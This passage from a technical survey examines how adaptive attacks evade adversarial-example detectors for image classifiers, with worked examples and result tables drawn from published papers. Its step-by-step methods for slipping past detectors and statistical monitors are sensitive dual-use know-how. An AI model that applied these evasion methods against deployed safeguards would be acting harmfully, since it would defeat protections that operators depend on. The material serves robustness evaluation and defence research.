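| Image A | 2 | −5 | −3 | No, the label is still correct |
| Image B | −1 | −1 | −2 | Yes |

Image A has the lower joint loss, so a search that minimises this loss would choose it over image B. Bryniarski and colleagues call this problem perturbation waste. The attack has used so much of its budget making image A look more normal than it needs to that too little is left to change the label. The opposite can also happen, where the classifier confidently mislabels an image but the detector easily catches it.

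Cutting off each term at zero, as Carlini and Wagner did with their density penalty, removes the incentive to overshoot. Image A would then have a joint loss of 2 and image B a loss of 0. But the attacker still needs a suitable λ while both terms are above zero.

### Selective and orthogonal gradient descent

Bryniarski and colleagues avoid λ by working on one goal at a time. Before each step, their selective projected gradient descent checks whether the classifier gives the image the target label. If it doesn't, the step lowers only the classifier loss. If it does, the step lowers only the detector score. The attack never adds the two gradients together, so it doesn't matter if one is much larger than the other.

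The attack can still fail when the classifier's and detector's gradients point in nearly opposite directions. A step that lowers the detector score may lose the target label, and the next step may restore the label but raise the score again. The image then moves back and forth across the class boundary without fooling both at once.

Orthogonal projected gradient descent tries to prevent this by removing the part of each step that would affect the other goal. With the earlier gradients, (3, 1) for the classifier and (−2, 2) for the detector, a step towards the target label works like this:

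1. Multiply the gradients entry by entry and add the results: 3 × (−2) + 1 × 2 = −4.
2. Divide by the squared length of the detector's gradient, which is 8, to get −0.5.
3. Multiply the detector's gradient by −0.5. The result, (1, −1), is the part of the classifier's gradient that lies along the detector's.
4. Subtract it from the classifier's gradient: (3, 1) − (1, −1) = (2, 2).

The new direction is at right angles to the detector's gradient, so a small step against it leaves the detector score almost unchanged. With a step size of α, this lowers the classifier loss by about 8α. A step against the full gradient, (3, 1), with the same α would lower the loss by about 10α but raise the detector score by about 4α. The attacker therefore accepts a reduction in classifier loss that is about a fifth smaller to avoid raising the detector score.

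Once the image has the target label, the attacker instead removes from the detector's gradient the part that lies along the classifier's, which leaves (−0.8, 2.4).

This calculation follows Bryniarski and colleagues' description in words. Their printed formula, read in the usual notation, would instead give (4.2, 1.4) for the first step. That vector is longer than the classifier's gradient but points the same way, so it would raise the detector score as before.

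A step at a right angle to the other goal's gradient avoids undoing progress on that goal only if the step is small. Clipping the image to fit the perturbation budget can change the step's direction, as can taking the sign of the gradient, which the standard L∞ version of PGD does. If the two gradients are exactly opposite, removing the shared part leaves no step to take, but this is unlikely in an image with thousands of pixel values.

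### Results on four detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tested these attacks on four published detectors.

*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) introduced the trapdoor detector, which relies on weaknesses planted in the classifier on purpose. For each class, the designers scatter five small squares of random colours faintly over some training images and train the classifier to give those images that class's label. This creates a shortcut that an attacker's search should find before any natural weakness. The designers record the average activity that the pattern causes inside the classifier, and the detector flags any image that causes very similar activity.

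Dense-layer analysis, from *DLA* by Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019), uses a second neural network to read the activity of the classifier's dense (fully connected) layers. The sensitivity inconsistency detector compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier, whose input has passed through a wavelet transform. Its designers expect the transform to affect attacked images more than clean ones, because attacked images tend to lie near sharply curved class boundaries.

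The fourth detector borrows from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) measures how each difference between neighbouring pixels relates to the next, since an attacker's changes disturb these patterns.

The table gives the attacks' success rates with an L∞ budget of ε = 0.01, less than 3 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. An attack succeeds if the classifier gives the image a randomly chosen wrong label and the detector, set to a 5% false-positive rate, doesn't flag it. The original claims are as Bryniarski and colleagues report them.

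| Detector | Trained on attacks? | Original claim | Orthogonal attack | Selective attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors (CIFAR-10) | No | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense-layer analysis (CIFAR-10) | Yes | At most 13% | 37% | 83% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency (CIFAR-10) | Not stated by Bryniarski and colleagues | At most 9% | 93% | 91% |
| Steganalysis (ImageNet) | Yes | 3% | 99% | Not run |

At the more usual budget of 8/255, at least one of the two attacks succeeded on every image for all four detectors. Even at ε = 0.01, the better attack succeeded on 44% to 93% of images when the false-positive rate was raised to 50%, which means the detector was rejecting half of all clean inputs.

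The orthogonal attack was meant to improve on the selective one, but it did much worse against dense-layer analysis. A tester who ran only the orthogonal attack would have concluded that the detector stopped most attacks at the smaller budget. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly and say it may not suit future defences.

The paper compares its results with the detector designers' claims, not with a well-tuned joint loss on the same detectors. The table therefore shows that an informed attacker can evade these detectors, but not how much of that success comes from avoiding λ.

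#### What the four cases say about unsupervised detectors

The trapdoor result is the most relevant to unsupervised detectors. Shan and colleagues' detector learns from patterns they planted and uses no attack images. It relies on the assumption that the attacker's search will fall into the trap. The search usually did when they ran six standard attacks, but they acknowledge that their mathematical analysis doesn't prove it always will. When Bryniarski and colleagues included similarity to the planted pattern in the attack as the detector score, the search avoided the trap and found other weaknesses.

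Shan and colleagues' basic threat model gives the attacker the classifier but not the detector, so the 2% and the 100% probably apply to attackers with different knowledge. They also report that the defence is weakened by attacks tailored to trapdoors, which they developed with an outside collaborator before publication.

Dense-layer analysis and Liu and colleagues' steganalysis detector were trained on attacked images, so they are only indirect evidence about detectors fitted to clean data. Liu and colleagues tested each version of their detector on the same attack they had trained it on. They argued that an attacker couldn't directly target it because it isn't a neural network, and they left designing such an attack as an open problem.

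Bryniarski and colleagues only partly solve that problem. They rewrote the pixel statistics to have usable gradients, but they replaced the original final stage, an ensemble of linear classifiers, with a small neural network. They also tested only the simpler of two sets of statistics, saying that the more complex one offers a marginal benefit. Liu and colleagues' results suggest a larger benefit against C&W attacks. Their detector correctly identified 68% of attacked images with the simpler set and 91% with the more complex one, which also produced fewer false alarms. The 99% therefore shows that an attacker can evade the simpler statistics, but not that the strongest version of the original detector would fail as badly.

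More direct evidence comes from Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026). In *Learning to Verify*, they directly attacked each of three scores that a designer can compute without attack images, using a budget of 8/255 on three data sets. The scores were the classifier's highest class probability, an "energy" score computed from all the logits, and a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between features. Between 97% and 100% of the images that reached their target label also got past a detector set to a false-positive rate of about 5%.

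On CIFAR-10, the three scores had AUCs below 3%, so attacked images nearly always scored as more normal than clean ones. The attack might therefore have succeeded with a smaller budget. When the score is the highest class probability, fooling the classifier hardly conflicts with fooling the detector, because making the classifier more confident in the wrong label also makes the image look less suspicious.

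### Detectors trained on adaptive attacks

A designer can respond by training the detector on attacks aimed at it. The designer can then no longer claim that the detector needs no attack examples, even if they still set the threshold using clean images.

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) propose a method of this kind, called RADAR, in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*. They leave the classifier alone and train a separate network to tell clean images from attacked ones. They first trained it on ordinary PGD images, which it then detected perfectly, but orthogonal attacks almost always evaded it. They then continued the training, making new orthogonal attacks against the current detector for each batch of images. The table shows how often orthogonal attacks succeeded at a budget of 16/255 and a 5% false-positive rate, averaged over six network architectures:

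| Data set | Before RADAR | After RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 1% |
| SVHN | 98% | 0% |
| ImageNet (50 classes) | 98% | 0% |

The improvement is large, but the test attacks were orthogonal, selective and ordinary PGD, which are all closely related to the attack used in training. The results are therefore weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

The near-zero rates may also be too low. Lapid and colleagues found that their attacks generally succeeded less often as the budget grew, and that on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the success rate reached 17% at some budgets. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so if the 17% came from a budget below 16/255, as the trend suggests, the attack at 16/255 missed adversarial examples that its budget allowed.

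Lapid and colleagues also say there is no trade-off between accuracy on clean and attacked images, because their method doesn't modify the classifier. That is true of the classifier alone, but a system that rejects 5% of clean inputs gives no answer for them, even though the classifier would have labeled most of them correctly.

*New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) reports a similar recovery for another detector. An adapted PGD attack cut the detection rate to about 51%, and five rounds of further training raised the rate to about 96%. Such a recovery is convincing only if the attacker can then attack the retrained detector, since images made against an older version show little about the new one's weaknesses.

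#### A more modest result

Vashagh and Razavi-Far found a smaller benefit from training on adaptive attacks. They start with a copy of the classifier, which they call a verifier, and train it to recover the correct label from images that fool both the original classifier and the current verifier. The detector's score is

1 − (the verifier's probability for the label the classifier chose)

so the system rejects an image if the verifier gives little support to the classifier's answer. They set a separate threshold for each class from clean images, and the overall false-positive rate was between 5.1% and 5.6%. This table shows the share of successful targeted attacks that got past the verifier:

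| Attack on classifier and verifier together | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, the kind used in training (L∞, 8/255) | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| APGD, a variant of PGD (L∞, 8/255) | 57.5% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| AutoAttack images refined with PGD (L∞, 8/255) | 57.1% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| C&W-style attack (L2, distance up to 3) | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

Training on adaptive attacks helped. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed it in one test on CIFAR-10, the share of PGD attacks that evaded the verifier rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. But even with this training, more than half of the L∞ attacks evaded the verifier on every data set. The verifier had trained on seven-step attacks but faced 80-step attacks in the test. It is unclear whether RADAR did so much better because of its design or because it faced weaker attacks.

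The verifier's protection almost disappeared under the L2 attack on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which the size of the budget may partly explain. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 gives an L2 distance of only about 1.7, so the attack's limit of 3 allows a much larger overall change than any in the verifier's training. STL-10 photographs are larger, at 96 by 96 pixels, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of about 5.2, and a limit of 3 is tighter by that measure. If the experiments used the photographs at full size, this could explain why the L2 attack succeeded less often than the others on STL-10.

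## Why have detectors failed after passing their authors' adaptive tests?

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also tested it with an adaptive attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) studied thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. The designers had tested almost all of them this way, but the paper's attacks still reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what the designers had claimed. For twelve of the thirteen defences, the designers confirmed the results.

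Some of the thirteen defences try to label attacked images correctly instead of detecting them. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the sample is not random, but they reported the results for every defence they chose.

The researchers who broke these detectors used only well-known techniques, so they blame how the detectors' designers had built the original tests. Some designers had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. Others had written a loss function that did not match the attacker's goal.

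### Losses with the wrong optimum

A joint loss with a badly chosen λ can make a search fail, but a better search or a different λ may fix that. With some losses, even a perfect search can fail, because the image with the best possible loss may not fool the system. Tramèr and colleagues call these losses inconsistent and list this problem for five of the thirteen defences.

Their clearest example is a defence by Yin, Kolouri and Rohde (2020), which has a separate detector for each class. Each detector gives an image a score h that should be high only for genuine members of its class. In one version, the system labels the image with the highest-scoring class and rejects it if even that score is too low. The designers' adaptive attack tried to maximise

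max of hᵢ(x′) over all classes i except the correct one

Suppose a picture of a bird scores 6 for "bird" and 2 for "automobile", and the attacker tries to maximize the "automobile" score. If the attack raises both scores by 5, to 11 and 7, the system still classifies the picture as a bird. Even a perfect search for the highest "automobile" score could therefore fail to change the classification.

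Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a target class, raised its score relative to the highest other score until the target scored highest, and only then raised it further. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the system's accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37%.

In the other version, an ordinary classifier picks the label, and only the detector for that label is used to accept or reject the image. The designers' attack fooled the classifier and then raised the highest detector score among all the wrong classes, which might come from a detector that wasn't used. Targeting the detector for the label the classifier picked cut accuracy from 30% to 11%.

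Yin and colleagues trained their detectors on attacked images, so the detectors are not unsupervised, but a designer could make the same mistake with any detector. The mistake is also easy to miss. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the defence to hold, and they write that its designers "seemed to have done everything right". They think most of the accuracy that remained after their attack is probably real.

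### The Odds are Odd

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) based the detector in *The Odds are Odd* on the idea that random noise should disturb an adversarial example more than a clean image. The detector adds many samples of noise δ to the image and measures how the logits change. If y is the label the classifier chose and i is any other class, the detector computes s₁ + s₂, where

s₁ = average over δ of [zᵢ(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ)]

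s₂ = z_y(x) − zᵢ(x)

s₂ is the chosen label's lead over class i without noise, and s₁ is class i's lead over the chosen label with noise. If noise has no effect, they sum to zero. The detector flags the image if the sum exceeds a threshold for any class i, and the designer sets the thresholds to give a fixed false-positive rate.

These invented numbers show how different attacks affect the two terms:

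| Image | s₂ (label's lead without noise) | s₁ (rival's lead with noise) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | −9 | 1 |
| PGD | 40 | −25 | 15 |
| C&W at κ = 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

PGD keeps increasing the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, so s₂ becomes abnormally large. C&W stops just across the class boundary, which keeps s₂ small, but a little noise then pushes the image back to its original class and makes s₁ large. With a threshold of 3, the detector would catch both.

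Roth and colleagues ran an adaptive test that combined PGD with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many samples of noise. The resulting images keep their wrong label when the detector adds noise, so s₁ is lower. But PGD still makes the classifier overconfident, so the detector can catch them through s₂.

Tramèr and colleagues reasoned that an attacked image should be about as confident, and about as stable under noise, as an ordinary clean image. They took a clean image x_t from another class and used PGD to minimise

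‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂²

which makes the attacked image's logits match those of the clean one. This gives s₂ a normal value and always fooled the classifier in their tests. Roth and colleagues had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Against the new attack, the detector caught 17% with one kind of noise and 10% with ten kinds. Ten kinds give clean images more chances to set off a false alarm, so the designer has to make each threshold more lenient.

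The logit-matching attack does not control s₁ directly. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the attack over noise, the detector flagged none of the adversarial images, a lower rate than for clean images. Both groups used EOT, but Roth and colleagues applied it to a loss that made the classifier overconfident. Hosseini and colleagues (2019) independently found a very similar attack.

Earlier research found that it is hard to match another image's logits on an adversarially trained classifier. Tramèr and colleagues therefore expect that logit matching would probably fail if the detector protected such a classifier. They leave open whether a better attack would succeed.

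### Turning a Weakness into a Strength

*Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) also proposed a detector for images too close to a class boundary or too far from one. The detector checks whether noise changes the classifier's probabilities too much. It then attacks the image and counts the steps needed to change the label. If the count is too high, the image is suspiciously far from the boundary.

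One detector's creators tested its two checks with an adaptive attack that summed four loss terms, one for fooling the classifier and three for evading the checks. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could minimise all four at once and suspected that the classifier term dominated the others.

They also found that the designers' version of PGD left out the usual step of taking the gradient's sign. When a classifier is very confident, the gradient of its cross-entropy loss can be 100,000 times smaller than when it is unsure, so the attack could barely change the input. At a budget of 0.1, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with a loss based on logits, although the two losses usually give results within a few percentage points of each other.

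The replacement attack doesn't need a joint loss. Tramèr and colleagues used ordinary PGD to make a high-confidence adversarial image x′, then blended it with the original:

x_α = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x

They searched for a value of α that passed both checks. If a blend was stable under noise but too far from the boundary, they moved it closer, and if it was close but unstable, they moved it away. If it failed both checks, they started again with a new x′. This cut the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the images.

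The detector also left out the gradient's sign when counting steps, which made the count a poor measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with standard PGD, so their result doesn't rule out a corrected version.

### Testing a batch of inputs

Some detectors test whether a batch of inputs comes from the same distribution as a set of clean images. The statistics of fifty images may reveal changes too subtle to notice in one.

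These detectors often use a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts with a kernel k(x, y), which is close to 1 when two images have similar features and close to 0 when they don't. For a clean set X and a new batch Y,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

where the first two averages are over pairs of different images from the same set, and the third is over pairs with one image from each. If both sets come from the same distribution, all three averages should be about equal and the result is close to zero. But suppose the attacked images are tightly bunched and far from the clean ones, so that the averages are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4. MMD² is then 0.5 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.4.

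To decide whether a value is too high, the detector repeatedly mixes the two sets, splits them at random and recomputes the statistic. It flags the batch if the real split gives a higher value than about 95% of the random ones. This requires no attack images and limits false alarms to about 5% of clean batches, provided that clean traffic resembles the reference set.

Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, point out that statistical detectors assume a batch is either entirely clean or entirely attacked. This assumption strengthens the signal but makes the detectors less practical, since an attacker may send only a few adversarial images among many ordinary ones.

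*USAD* shows how much detection depends on the proportion of adversarial images in a batch. This table gives the share of 50-image batches that each of two detectors flagged when the batches mixed clean images with PGD images with a budget of 4/255. SAMMD, by Gao and colleagues (2021), applies MMD to the features just before the classifier's final layer. USAD uses two other statistics.

| Share of the batch that is clean | SAMMD | USAD |
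|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 100% |
| 40% | 34% | 100% |
| 60% | 20% | 90% |
| 80% | 5% | 35% |
| 100% (false alarms) | 4% | 4% |

USAD tolerates much more dilution, but it also fails when adversarial images make up a small enough share of the batch. In a test with stronger PGD images (8/255), it flagged only 6.7% of 1,000-image batches that contained 10 of them, barely more than its 5% false-alarm target. Larger batches help only up to a point, because the size of the clean reference set also limits the test. An attacker who can spread adversarial images thinly enough among clean ones can therefore evade detection without changing them.

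### The statistical indistinguishability attack

Gao and colleagues had tested SAMMD with an adaptive attack of their own and claimed it was secure. Kaya and colleagues then designed the statistical indistinguishability attack (SIA), which alters a whole batch of images together. It minimises

γ · MMD(guide images, attacked images) + Σⱼ L(xⱼ + Δⱼ, Tⱼ)

where Δⱼ is the change to image xⱼ, Tⱼ is the wrong label the attacker wants for it, and L is the classifier's loss. The guide images are clean images that already have the target labels. The first term makes the attacked batch resemble them statistically, and the second gives each image its wrong label. The attack averages the MMD over three sets of guide images so that it doesn't fit the peculiarities of one set.

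Kaya and colleagues altered 250 images at a time, using 200 PGD steps and an L∞ budget of 0.03, slightly less than 8/255. When they matched the features that SAMMD uses from a CIFAR-10 classifier, it flagged only 1% of 100-image batches. It had flagged every batch of ordinary PGD images, even when batches contained only 30 images.

#### Why matching one layer isn't enough

An MMD test on a different layer could still catch these images. Tests on layers before the 14th flagged 80% to 100% of the batches. When Kaya and colleagues attacked by matching the 5th layer instead, a test on that layer flagged 3% of batches, but a test on the 14th layer flagged all of them.

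They therefore added up the MMD over all layers, with the same weight γ for each. After that, no layer's test flagged more than 3% of 100-image batches. Raising γ makes the batch harder to detect, but eventually it stops the attack from changing labels:

| γ | Images that get their target label | 300-image batches that SAMMD flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

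At γ = 32, SAMMD flags attacked batches about as often as it would flag clean ones, and the attacker gives up only 3% of the images. Kaya and colleagues found this weight by trying a range of values against the detector, so the result assumes an attacker who can do the same.

They also tried matching each attacked image to a single clean one, as Tramèr and colleagues did with logits. Tests on most layers still flagged over 60% of these batches. Two images with similar features at one layer may have quite different features at another, so a single clean image is hard to imitate throughout the network. SIA only has to match the distribution of clean features, so an attacked image can resemble different clean images at different layers.

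#### Where the attack is weaker

With a VGG-16 classifier, SAMMD flagged 28% of 300-image batches. It also did better with more data, flagging 78% of batches when Kaya and colleagues gave it 2,000 attacked images, half for tuning its kernel and half for the test.

Keeping the classifier secret also helped the defender. When images made on one ResNet-50 were sent to another that had been trained separately, only 46% got their target label, and the test on the most sensitive layer flagged 84% of 100-image batches. However, the average across layers was only 20%, and a defender wouldn't know in advance which layer to use. The attack was also harder against an adversarially trained classifier, where 42% of the images succeeded and SAMMD flagged 37% of 300-image batches. A larger budget of 0.07 raised the success rate to 82%, while SAMMD flagged 46%.

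### Can one attack test every detector?

Kaya and colleagues propose SIA as a standard test that researchers can use without adapting it to each detector. They tried the same images on four detectors that examine one image at a time. This table shows each detector's false-positive rate when it catches 95% of attacks (guessing would give 95%). It also shows the AUC for false-positive rates below 20%, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5.

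| Detector | False positives, PGD | False positives, SIA | Partial AUC, PGD | Partial AUC, SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 40% | 95% | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| I-defender | 34% | 92% | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Odds | 56% | 88% | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| JTLA | 83% | 90% | 0.62 | 0.60 |

SIA clearly defeats kernel density and is only somewhat less effective against I-defender. Both detectors check whether an image's features are typical of its class, and SIA imitates those typical features.

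The JTLA result is much less informative. The detector already did badly against ordinary PGD, so SIA could not lower its performance much further. It did well against DDN, another static attack, with a partial AUC above 0.9. These results suggest that JTLA is unreliable even against attacks that aren't designed to evade it, but they are weak evidence about how well it would withstand an adaptive attack.

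Odds has faced both a general attack and one designed specifically for it. SIA, the general attack, left it with a partial AUC of 0.65, whereas the attack designed by Tramèr and colleagues reduced its detection rate to zero. The two groups used different classifiers and measures, but a designer who had run only SIA could reasonably have thought that Odds still had some value.

This supports Tramèr and colleagues' view that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. They argue that for any particular attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. A standard attack like SIA is still useful as a minimum test because a detector that fails it has a serious problem, but passing it is much weaker evidence that a detector is robust.

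### Three recent detectors

U-CAN, the detector that Mizrahi and colleagues introduced in 2025, came out well after these warnings. So did two detectors from 2026, USAD in June and the verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far in November. Their designers report very different amounts of adaptive testing:

| | U-CAN | USAD | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in training | None | None | Adaptive PGD |
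| How the threshold is set | Best value for each test attack | Random splits of the reference set and the new batch | Clean images |
| Adaptive attacks reported | None | PGD (L∞, 4/255, 5 steps); C&W (L2, 200 steps) | PGD and APGD (L∞, 8/255, 80 steps); C&W (L2, up to 3, 160 steps) |
| Main adaptive result | None | Flags 82% of 10-image PGD batches and 45% of 50-image C&W batches | Misses about 57% of PGD images and 96% of C&W images on CIFAR-10 |

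The descriptions of the adaptive attacks on USAD and the verifier don't mention random restarts. All of these results come from the detectors' designers, and it is unclear whether anyone else has attacked these detectors.

#### U-CAN

U-CAN attaches small networks to several layers of a classifier without changing the classifier. Mizrahi and colleagues train these networks on clean images to pull each class into a tight cluster and push the clusters apart. An existing detector, such as one that compares an image with its nearest neighbours, then runs on the features these networks produce. Neither training the networks nor choosing the layers requires adversarial examples.

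The published scores do depend on attacks, however, because the designers report the F1 score at the best threshold for each combination of attack, classifier and data set. An operator who doesn't know the attack couldn't choose that threshold.

F1 scores can also make a detector look better than it is. If half the images are attacked, a detector that flags everything has an F1 score of 67%. With the nearest-neighbour detector and a budget of 16/255, U-CAN averaged 83% against AutoAttack, but it scored only 65% on CIFAR-10 with the VGG-16 classifier. Many of the weaker detectors in the same comparison scored almost exactly 67%, so the test sets probably contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

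U-CAN's designers ran strong static attacks, with 200 steps for PGD and C&W, but none of these attacks tried to evade the detector. Its resistance to informed attackers is therefore unknown. A natural test would make the attacked image's features match those of clean images in the target class, in every small network that the detector reads. An attacker could try this because gradients can pass through these networks, though the tighter clusters might make it harder than with ordinary features.

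#### The verifier

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their verifier much more severely than Odds's designers had tested Odds, and it did not pass the way Odds had. The table gives miss rates at a false-positive rate of about 5%. At 1%, the verifier caught only 22% of adaptive PGD images on CIFAR-10.

The attack used in training has a mismatch like the one Tramèr and colleagues found elsewhere. To evade the verifier, an image must make it support the classifier's wrong label, but the training attack only pushes the verifier away from the correct label. If the classifier labels a bird an automobile and the verifier labels it a truck, the attack may do very well on its training loss, yet the detector would probably reject the image. Pushing the verifier towards the classifier's label might produce more useful training images, though the existing ones may still teach the verifier to recover correct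 labels.

#### USAD

USAD looks for two differences between a batch and the clean reference set. The variance discrepancy (VD) compares how widely the features spread out. With the kernel that *USAD* uses, the spread is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of images in the set, and

VD = (spread of X − spread of Y)²

The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) measures how features respond to noise. The detector makes 200 noisy copies of each image, computes the covariance of their features, and uses MMD to compare these covariances between the two sets. It then combines VD and PCD, allowing for how they vary together on clean images.

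USAD needs no attack images to run, but knowledge of attacks influenced its design. Its designers introduced VD after observing that attacked batches differed from clean ones in spread even when their MMD values overlapped. They also fixed some kernel bandwidths without explaining how they chose them. The exact bandwidths probably matter little, because varying the bandwidth sixteenfold changed the detection rate by less than one percentage point in a test on PGD.

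For the adaptive test, they attacked each statistic separately. The table shows how often each one flagged a batch of ordinary PGD images, followed by how often it flagged a batch made to evade it:

| Batch size | VD | PCD | USAD (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% → 19% | 49% → 39% | 100% → 82% |
| 20 | 100% → 33% | 83% → 71% | 100% → 99.8% |
| 50 | 100% → 61% | 100% → 91% | 100% → 100% |

The combination looks much stronger than either part, but the attack took only five steps, each a fifth of the budget, compared with 200 steps for SIA. A pixel that starts at its original value can reach the edge of the budget only if all five steps push it the same way, which leaves little room to correct an early mistake.

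Results elsewhere in *USAD* confirm that the adaptive attack missed better options. USAD flagged only 30% of 50-image batches made with ordinary AutoAttack at a budget of 1/255, even though AutoAttack does not take the detector into account. Those images also fall within the adaptive attack's budget of 4/255, so the attacker could have used them instead of the ones that USAD caught every time. However, the smaller budget probably fools the classifier on fewer images, and the 30% was measured only on images that did fool it.

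In the longer adaptive test, which used C&W, USAD flagged 45% of 50-image batches, whose images had changed by an average L2 distance of just 0.072. Much of the drop from 100% may be due to these small changes, since USAD flagged only 53% of ordinary C&W batches at 1/255. USAD still did better than PFD, which examines images individually and caught none of the images made to evade it.

An attack like SIA might be a harder test for USAD. If it matched the full distribution of clean features, it would also match their spread, so VD would have nothing to detect. But SIA does not control how the features respond to noise, so PCD might still detect the batch. The attacker would probably also have to include the noise in the objective, as Tramèr and colleagues did to reduce the detection rate of Odds to zero.

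## How can a reader tell that an evaluation used too weak an attack?

An attack on a detector can fail because no image within the budget fools the system, or because the attack didn't find the images that do. Both failures look the same in a table of results, but a reader can often tell them apart by checking whether the published results are consistent with each other. Someone with the code can also try the attack on a network known to be vulnerable.

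### Checking the results against each other

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* lists relationships that should hold whenever an attack works properly. For example, a multi-step attack should do better than a single-step one. The list is mainly about classifiers, and most of it needs some adapting for detectors.

#### Unlimited budgets

An attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, if only by replacing it with a genuine picture of something else. This also works against a detector, because one with a 5% false-positive rate accepts about 95% of genuine pictures, and the attacker can choose one of those. The success rate should therefore reach 100% once the allowed change is large enough. If it levels off at 60%, the attack is too weak to find inputs that would succeed.

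A detector can remain effective at larger perturbation budgets than a classifier can. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. A detector could still reject grey images, but at a budget of 1 the attacker can turn any image into any other, including one the detector accepts.

Raghuram and colleagues report that JTLA, their nearest-neighbour detector, missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks on MNIST with an L2 budget of 8.9, at a false-positive rate of up to 20%. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, points out that this budget is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of a different class. For a typical digit, the attacker could therefore submit a real picture of another digit, and JTLA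 should accept about 80% of those pictures. The attack used in the evaluation must have missed these easy solutions.

#### Larger budgets and more steps

Raising the budget should never lower the attack's success rate, because the attacker can still use any smaller change that worked. A curve of success rate against budget can correctly fall only if it shows changes of exactly the stated size, since a detector may detect larger changes more easily, as ADA did. To avoid such drops, a tester can count an image as successfully attacked at a given budget if any attack at that budget or a smaller one succeeded on it.

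A reader can also check the number of attack steps. If doubling it raises the success rate, the original attack stopped too early. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, gradient attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. The adaptive PGD attack on USAD used five steps, though with half that budget.

Giving an attack more steps shouldn't lower its success rate, but it can if the attack keeps only its last image. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found this problem in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for making adversarial examples. The code returns the final image even if it isn't adversarial and an earlier one was. The problem is probably worse with a detector, because an image that evades both the classifier and the detector at step 40 may be classified correctly again, or trigger the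 detector, by step 50. The attack should save any image that evades both along the way.

#### Attacks without gradients

An attack that uses gradients should do at least as well as one that uses only the system's outputs, both on average and on nearly every image, because it has more information. Random guessing is an even simpler comparison. If 100,000 random changes within the budget turn up an adversarial example that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack needs improvement.

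Comparing a gradient-based attack with a gradient-free one is fair only if both try to evade the detector. The Boundary attack, for example, needs only a yes-or-no answer at each point, so a tester can define "yes" as "wrong label and not flagged" and start the search from an image of another class that the detector accepts. If a gradient-free attack ignores the detector, the tester learns little from its failure. But if it succeeds where the adaptive gradient attack failed, the adaptive attack was clearly too weak. This comparison is less useful for detectors that rely on randomness, because gradient-free attacks also tend to fail against them.

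*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that these checks are neither necessary nor sufficient. An evaluation can pass all of them and still be wrong.

### Gradient masking

When a gradient-free attack beats a gradient attack, the usual reason is gradient masking. The system still has adversarial examples nearby, but its gradients don't lead to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of masking that their own design caused. It distinguishes three causes:

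- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step such as rounding.
- Stochastic gradients vary from one run to the next because the defence is random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use after passing through a very long computation.

One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.62, 0.66 and 0.69 all become 1111110000. The row changes only when the value crosses a multiple of 0.1, so a small change to the value usually has no effect and the gradient is zero.

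The defence's designers combined this encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their own gradient attack, at an L∞ budget of 0.031. Their results also showed that this attack may have been too weak, because adversarial examples made on a different network, without using the defended network's gradients, cut accuracy to 67%.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the defence by using the real encoding to compute the network's output and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. This method, which they call "backward pass differentiable approximation", reduced accuracy to 30%, lower than the 47% they measured for a network with adversarial training and no encoding.

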